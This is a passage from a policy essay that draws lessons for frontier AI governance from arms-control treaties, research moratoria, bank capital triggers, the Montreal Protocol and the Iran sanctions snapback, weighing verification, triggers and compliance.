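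Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936. The new treaty cut the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would go back to 16 if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept the cut by 1 April 1937. Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Japan, one of the five, refused five days before the deadline.

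The United States asked the other powers once more, then chose 16-inch guns for its next two battleships. Britain was already building five battleships with 14-inch guns, according to The Spectator's *The 16-inch Gun*, and kept to that size. Because Britain had acted as if the condition would be met, its ships had smaller guns than the treaty allowed.

| | Largest gun | Largest battleship |
|---|---|---|
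| Washington treaty, 1922 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| London treaty, March 1936 | 14 inches, if all five powers agreed | 35,000 tons |
| After Japan's refusal, April 1937 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| Protocol of June 1938 | 16 inches | 45,000 tons |
| Japan's *Yamato*, outside the treaty | 18.1 inches | about 64,000 tons |

The 1936 treaty also had an escalator clause, Article 25, with a more exact trigger. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a party could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The party first had to state exactly what it planned, consult the other parties on keeping the increase small, and wait three months.

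Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan what it was building. Japan refused to say. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan called the request unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had not signed. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, wanted to invoke the clause. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), he admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship but argued that the secrecy itself affected American security.

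On 30 June 1938 the three parties raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being, according to Hansard (1938). Hull's suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which far exceeded even the new limit, in November 1937.

The clause let the three parties respond together and keep a common limit, though a looser one. However, the trigger depended on a fact the outsider could hide, so the parties had to stretch the wording. Anthropic's two promises to delay share this weakness, because rivals can hide their models. A clause of this kind should specify what happens when a rival refuses to give information.

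### The nuclear test moratorium

A state can also suspend an activity on its own and say what would make it resume. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend US nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested in the first days of November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, made the Soviet tests public within a week. He could have resumed US testing at once, but he held off, and the Soviet tests stopped.

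The promises then grew looser. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their test suspensions to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, Time reported. That December Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to test again and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

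On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever. A series that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, with a small underground test.

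The nuclear testing moratorium lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors, but it restrained only the explosions, so countries could still prepare for tests. An AI developer could likewise spend a pause preparing data, code and chips, then start a large training run on the day the pause ended.

The governments still disagreed about underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the governments signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

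### The 44 states of the test ban treaty

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, and the negotiators did not want a ban that left out a state able to build a bomb.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the 44 has a veto, so entry into force was unlikely from the start. Even if each had independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would have been about 10 percent (0.95^44).

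The ban has still had some effect. In its first 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty's monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests. However, the organisation that runs the stations can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was easier to bring into force because it required ratification by any 65 states. It took effect in April 1997, about six months before Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified it. A treaty on frontier AI could take effect in the same way, but its first members might then be countries with no frontier developers. If its drafters instead required ratification by the United States and China, either could block it.

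### Bans with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three states entrusted with the convention's official documents, yet it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, starting in 1989, and Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

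States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. These disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and it sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their peaceful uses. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for permitted purposes such as testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is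 now used to make plastics. Inspections are strictest for Schedule 1 and least strict for Schedule 3. The convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even if it is not on a schedule.

Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of them, in the United States, in July 2023.

Inspectors can confirm declared chemical weapons more easily than they can find hidden ones. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Six months later someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but none ever has.

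The difference between the two treaties is due partly to the weapons themselves, not only to the inspectors. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, which are hard to hide, whereas a biological programme can destroy its stocks and grow them again from a vial. AI models are more like biological weapons in this respect, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run a deleted model again.

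### Three ways out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice with one day left to run, and announced in January 2003 that it needed only that one remaining day to withdraw. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

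North Korea had produced plutonium as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept the plutonium when it left. A notice period for withdrawal can't undo this. The treaty would have been stronger if it had required departing states to give up what they had acquired as members, although somebody would still have had to enforce the rule.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began to break down over a suspected violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun as early as 2008. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August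 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that in such cases Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The 11 years between the first suspected tests and the US withdrawal fit this description. Concern about China also influenced the decision to leave. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind that the two members had given up, as Japan had done with battleships.

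New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments had already done so. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two sides reached no agreement before the treaty expired.

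Negotiators often set an end date because states will accept limits for ten years that they would not accept permanently. But the limit then lapses unless both sides renew it, and they may be on bad terms when the date arrives.

### The red line in Syria

A government can try to impose a red line on another state by threatening it. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that his view of the Syrian civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. He did not say how many that was or what he would do.

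In June 2013 US officials concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. The United States responded by promising more support for the opposition. On 21 August rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The US government put the dead at 1,429, but other counts were much lower.

Obama prepared to strike Syria. The British Parliament voted against joining him, and he then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

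The attacks continued, and international investigators found that Syrian forces had begun dropping chlorine on towns in 2014. Syria had not been required to hand over its chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules because it has so many ordinary uses. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, which meant that the government had kept some of its sarin or made more. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, international inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme.

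Critics say that Obama damaged the credibility of American threats by not striking Syria in 2013. His defenders answer that bombing could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The removal is better documented than the damage to credibility, and it probably would not have happened if Syria and Russia had thought a strike impossible.

Obama's vague wording let him treat the early, smaller attacks as falling short of the red line, which may have encouraged larger ones. But it also left him free to accept disarmament when Russia proposed it, because he had never promised a particular response. A promise to bomb after any chemical attack would have been clearer but might have achieved less.

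### Why arms control is rare

These agreements are exceptions, since states mostly build weapons without any agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because rivals could avoid the cost of an arms race by agreeing on its likely outcome in advance. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

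Their answer is that an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to aim its missiles. A workable agreement therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman express the need for openness as an inequality. Without the discount they apply to future gains, the monitored state has no reason to cheat if

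[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme produces the new weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which the cheat forfeits if monitors catch it or if it succeeds and reveals the weapon, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

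If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10 percent, monitors must detect at least 33 percent of attempts for the agreement to hold. If the programme can work twice as fast, so that *λ* is 20 percent and nothing else changes, they must detect about 88 percent. If inspections able to detect more than 60 percent would reveal too many military secrets, an agreement is possible only with the slower technology.

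Between the world wars, the major powers limited battleships because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a large ship for years. They failed to limit aircraft because a factory for civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such factories, but Britain feared that thorough inspections would expose its shortage of military supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

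Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons in 2003, yet it obstructed inspectors. The sites it protected most included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took Saddam's resistance to inspections as proof that he was hiding weapons.

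The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

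The naval treaties fit the theory imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but say they would soon have noticed large ones. But spies were much better at counting battleships than at estimating their tonnage. Germany began the *Bismarck* in 1936 under a 35,000-ton limit, yet the finished ship displaced more than 41,000 tons, and Japan concealed the true size of the *Yamato* for years.

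The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit the theory neatly either. With so little monitoring, the theory predicts no agreement, yet states signed one. This may be partly because the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up nothing more by signing. The Soviet Union then cheated, as the theory would predict.

The National Institute for Public Policy gives a simpler explanation, that hostile states won't give up weapons they consider essential to their aims. Coe and Vaynman reply that with good enough monitoring a state's intentions don't matter, because its rival would detect a violation and respond. The case of Iraq supports their argument, since its government refused open inspections even though it had no banned weapons to hide.

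### Where the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has one great advantage for arms control because training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, compares large computing centres with missile silos, which are also big, fixed in place and visible from outside. Computing centres also need a lot of power, and their chips come from a concentrated supply chain that governments can watch.

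He tests the comparison on an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it. Neither would have to stop. The purpose would be to avoid surprises. Both countries might want that if they expected the race to continue and neither expected a lead to last.

The 1936 naval treaty contains a precedent that Daley doesn't mention. Each party had to send the others the details of each warship, including its tonnage and guns, at least four months before starting construction. The rule applied only among the members, and Japan was not one.

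Arms control also shows that governments will never find a purely technical answer to how much checking is enough. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue like the opponents of a nuclear test ban, who pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and the digging might have exposed the test. Similarly, someone can always think of a way to hide a training run, and a politician who wants no agreement can treat each possible method as proof that verification is hopeless.

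### Where it breaks down

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how closely the two are integrated. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and are closely integrated, as in biotechnology. A computing centre is easy to find, but outsiders can't see what happens inside it, and the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the purpose of a training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

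During the Cold War, governments signed treaties about weapons they owned. Most of the secrets in AI belong to private companies, so a treaty would depend on developers, cloud providers and chipmakers that want to protect their trade secrets from rivals. This does not rule out a treaty, since the chemical industry accepted plant inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those companies did not make their money from the weapons the convention banned, whereas a limit on frontier training would apply directly to the product AI developers sell.

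Copying is a bigger problem. The 2,692 missiles that the two sides destroyed could not be used again, but a developer that deletes a model may still have a copy, and so may a thief. Daley concludes that monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model have provided "information, not a warning". He proposes that they follow each run while it is under way.

AI developers also work much faster than shipyards. A battleship took years to build, so a three-month wait under the escalator clause did little harm to the treaty's members. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a faster technology raises *λ*, and monitors have to catch a much larger share of attempts. Diplomacy would have to speed up too. Scientists spent two decades preparing the test ban treaty's monitoring system, and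 Daley says that is too long for AI.

A limit on AI would also become outdated faster than a limit on ships. A 35,000-ton ship stays roughly as dangerous as its guns and armour make it, but a model can gain new abilities without further training if its operator gives it more computing power to reason with for each answer. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, provided that governments treat it as a warning sign and keep revising what they measure.

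AI makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off worse in another way, because governments would use it to analyse whatever the monitors collected. Even records of when a company's chips were busy could reveal when its next model was due, if combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. Daley fears a vicious circle in which each side releases less data to guard against spying, the other becomes more suspicious, and its politicians demand more intrusive checks. He therefore thinks better monitoring technology could leave less room for an agreement.

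A neutral body could collect the records and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the body was honest and that no spy had infiltrated it. They would be hard to persuade of this after the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq.

Even perfect monitoring would not help if one side preferred to race. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, so neither expected a few more missiles to settle their rivalry. Daley warns that AI may be different. If a government believed that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system would stay ahead for good, it would want secrecy, and its rival would want early warning.

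## What do moratoria and automatic triggers in other fields show?

Biologists have twice agreed to halt risky research, in 1974 and in 2012, and both halts held. A later understanding that nobody should make gene-edited babies failed when one researcher ignored it. Rules that tie a fixed response to a stated trigger also have a mixed record. The ozone layer treaty almost eliminated the chemicals it first covered, but the capital rules for US banks often took effect too late, and governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are back in force.

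### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed some of his experiments for this reason.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They proposed that the halt last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. They admitted that they were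 acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

The letter was not binding, and many scientists protested. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended after seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists still didn't know how dangerous the work was, but most agreed that it could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest,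 they worked behind airlocks, showered on leaving, and used bacteria and DNA carriers that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in July 1976. No law backed them, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold its money. Researchers mostly followed the guidelines, but in early 1977 a group in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. As evidence accumulated that the dangers were minimal, the NIH relaxed the rules.

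AI developers' safety frameworks are similar, except that the developers write their own rules and don't depend on a funder like the NIH. Scientists also gave up little in the 1974 halt, and because the hazard turned out to be small, nobody learned whether they would have accepted a long halt.

### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, during a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such work.

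The pause lasted a year. The researchers ended it themselves in January 2013, saying that it had served its purpose because several governments had reviewed their safety rules. They asked laboratories in the United States or with US funding to wait for new American guidelines, which came a month later.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

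It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. In the procedure's first five years, the department's review panel considered only three projects, because the NIH decided which ones to send it and the procedure's definition of risky research left out much of the work that critics feared.

One grant from this period contained a precise conditional commitment. In 2016 the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell the NIH. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that an altered virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. The NIH also said that the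 viruses in the study were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. The threshold was clear, but the NIH relied on EcoHealth to report when a virus had passed it.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt, suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a stricter policy. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. The NIH then flagged dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and scientists disputed whether all of them were dangerous. Officials missed their September 2025 deadline for the new policy. A halt that ends when a policy is ready can last as long as officials take to write it, whatever researchers learn about the danger in the meantime.

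### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible" to use it in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate.

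The statement did not say who would decide when either condition had been met. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited the committee's report to support his plans.

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had simpler ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public.

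Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but carried no criminal penalty. A court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for clinical trials that use edited embryos.

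Most scientists respected the understanding, and the organisers of a third summit in 2023 repeated that heritable editing was unacceptable for the time being. But a norm against creating a gene-edited person fails with the first breach, because nobody can undo it, and the same is true of a norm against publishing a dangerous model's weights. The norm against heritable editing is also under commercial pressure, since at least two American start-ups announced research on editing embryos in 2025.

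### When a bank runs short of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. During the banking crisis of the 1980s, US regulators often let failing banks stay open, hoping they would recover. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls.

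These thresholds applied during the financial crisis that began in 2007. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio compares it with all assets. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' equity.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
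| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

The level of tier 1 capital for a well-capitalised bank is now 8 percent, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to the lower category. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised one within 90 days. They may also act early by downgrading a bank they find unsafe.

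A bank with $1 billion in risk-weighted assets and $85 million in capital has a capital ratio of 8.5 percent. If it loses $30 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to about 5.7 percent. The bank goes straight from adequately capitalised to significantly undercapitalised, with no time to carry out a plan.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed in that period, nearly half of them after two or fewer quarters at that level. Every failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. By the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were open and off the regulators' list of problem banks.

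The reason is that capital is a late signal. A bank makes reckless loans, borrowers later stop paying, and only then do the losses reduce its capital. GAO had reported this delay in 1991, the year Congress passed the law. It had also found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases, leniency that Congress tried to correct with a trigger auditors already knew was slow.

*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, credits the rules with limiting regulators' freedom to delay and helping to stop desperate banks from taking big risks in the hope of recovering. But regulators had usually noticed a bank's problems before its capital fell, and with no trigger at that stage, they often took forceful action too late.

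The same thing happened in 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. GAO found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. But Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198 percent in two years, compared with a median of 33 percent among similar banks. Supervisors had identified concerns at both banks as early as 2018. Their failure may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommends that Congress add triggers for warning signs such as poor management or too many loans of one kind. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

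This is an argument against relying on a single measure for AI, and against choosing a measure mainly because it is easy to count. Triggers based on incidents would be late in the same way.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

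The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This condition protected early members from giving up CFCs while most users carried on. Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty, the protocol named no states whose ratification was essential, and it took effect on time.

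A treaty on frontier AI could copy this rule by counting shares of computing power. The rule would work less well if one country held more than a third of the total, as the United States probably does, because that country could block the treaty alone.

The protocol also made its limits easy to tighten. Its members can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all of them without new ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a qualified majority is enough. They used this procedure in 1990 to turn the 50 percent cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment to the treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly have a quick procedure for lowering a compute threshold and a slower one for adding a new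 kind of danger.

Two other provisions gave countries more reason to join. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. In 1990, members also agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of re-equipping a refrigerator factory. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined within two years of that agreement. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for the fund for 2024–2026.

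Every UN member has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. But there has been serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

The treaty's success was not due to its design alone. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, and substitutes followed within a few years. Manufacturers could then give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but AI developers have no comparable substitute for their most capable models.

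### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. The other parties to the deal wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran violated it, but Russia or China might veto a new resolution. The negotiators therefore agreed on a mechanism known as snapback, which required a vote to keep the sanctions lifted rather than to restore them.

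Under this mechanism, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since each permanent member could veto that vote, any one of them could ensure that the sanctions returned, even if the others objected. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes the result as automatic.

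The process did not start automatically. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to start it, less than two months before the mechanism expired. Russia and China proposed a delay, but Security Council Report (2025) notes that Western members objected because the draft demanded no concessions from Iran. The Council twice failed to extend sanctions relief, and the UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as having been back in force since 27 September.

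Russia and China say the snapback never happened. In a joint letter, China, Iran and Russia (2025) argue that the three European governments had broken their commitments under the deal and had not completed its procedure for settling disputes. Russia and China add that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired. The European governments reply that they were still participants in the deal and had begun the dispute procedure in 2020.

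The wording favours the Europeans, since the resolution requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance. But the wording did not settle the matter in 2020 either, when the United States tried to use the mechanism, claiming that it still counted as a participant for this purpose. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return.

Although nobody could veto the return of the sanctions, Russia and China could still obstruct their enforcement. In September 2026 they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor compliance, which 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every state, while Russia and China do not recognise them.

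The snapback has not restored inspectors' access to Iran's main nuclear sites either, which they have not had since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. By then Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to the level needed for a bomb, and NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that the fate of this stockpile is uncertain. The attacks make it impossible to tell what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

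Reversing the vote could still be useful for AI. If an international body had to suspend a training run whenever a member reported a breach, and the run could resume only if the members agreed, no government could protect its own company with a veto. But the body would need inspectors with a permanent mandate and budget, and an agreed way to decide whether a report was valid. Otherwise the same governments could contest the suspension at the next stage.

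### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Discretion left | Cost of compliance | Number of actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Possible hazard, before any harm | Scientists decided when to resume | Seven months' delay | A small research field | Halt held; NIH rules mostly held and later loosened |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Public alarm over two experiments | Researchers decided when to resume | A year's delay | 39 signatories | Halt held |
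| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Work likely to make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Officials chose the projects and exemptions | Delayed or lost grants | 21 projects at first | 10 projects exempted; few reviews afterwards |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Any use in pregnancy before two conditions were met | Nobody appointed to judge the conditions | Low for most scientists | Any well-equipped laboratory with access to a fertility clinic | Broken by 2018; stricter law in China |
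| US bank capital, from 1991 | Capital ratios | Little once a bank crossed a line, much before | New capital, limits on business or closure | About 8,500 banks | Less leniency, but large losses |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Ratifications and share of consumption, then fixed dates | Members can vote to tighten the limits | Moderate, with substitutes and a fund | Every UN member | Near-complete phase-out, some cheating |
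| Sanctions on Iran, 2025 | A participant's complaint | Complete over whether to complain | Very high for Iran | Iran, six other states and the EU | Validity disputed, enforcement blocked |

The voluntary halts that held were short, required little sacrifice and were confined to a small group whose members knew one another. Gene editing was not confined to such a group, and one person was able to break the norm. Preset triggers reduced discretion where they applied, but people kept it at other steps. Bank regulators could still wait while capital looked healthy, the NIH could decide which projects counted, and Russia and China could refuse to staff a committee. Designers should therefore examine the steps just before and after a trigger as closely as the trigger itself.

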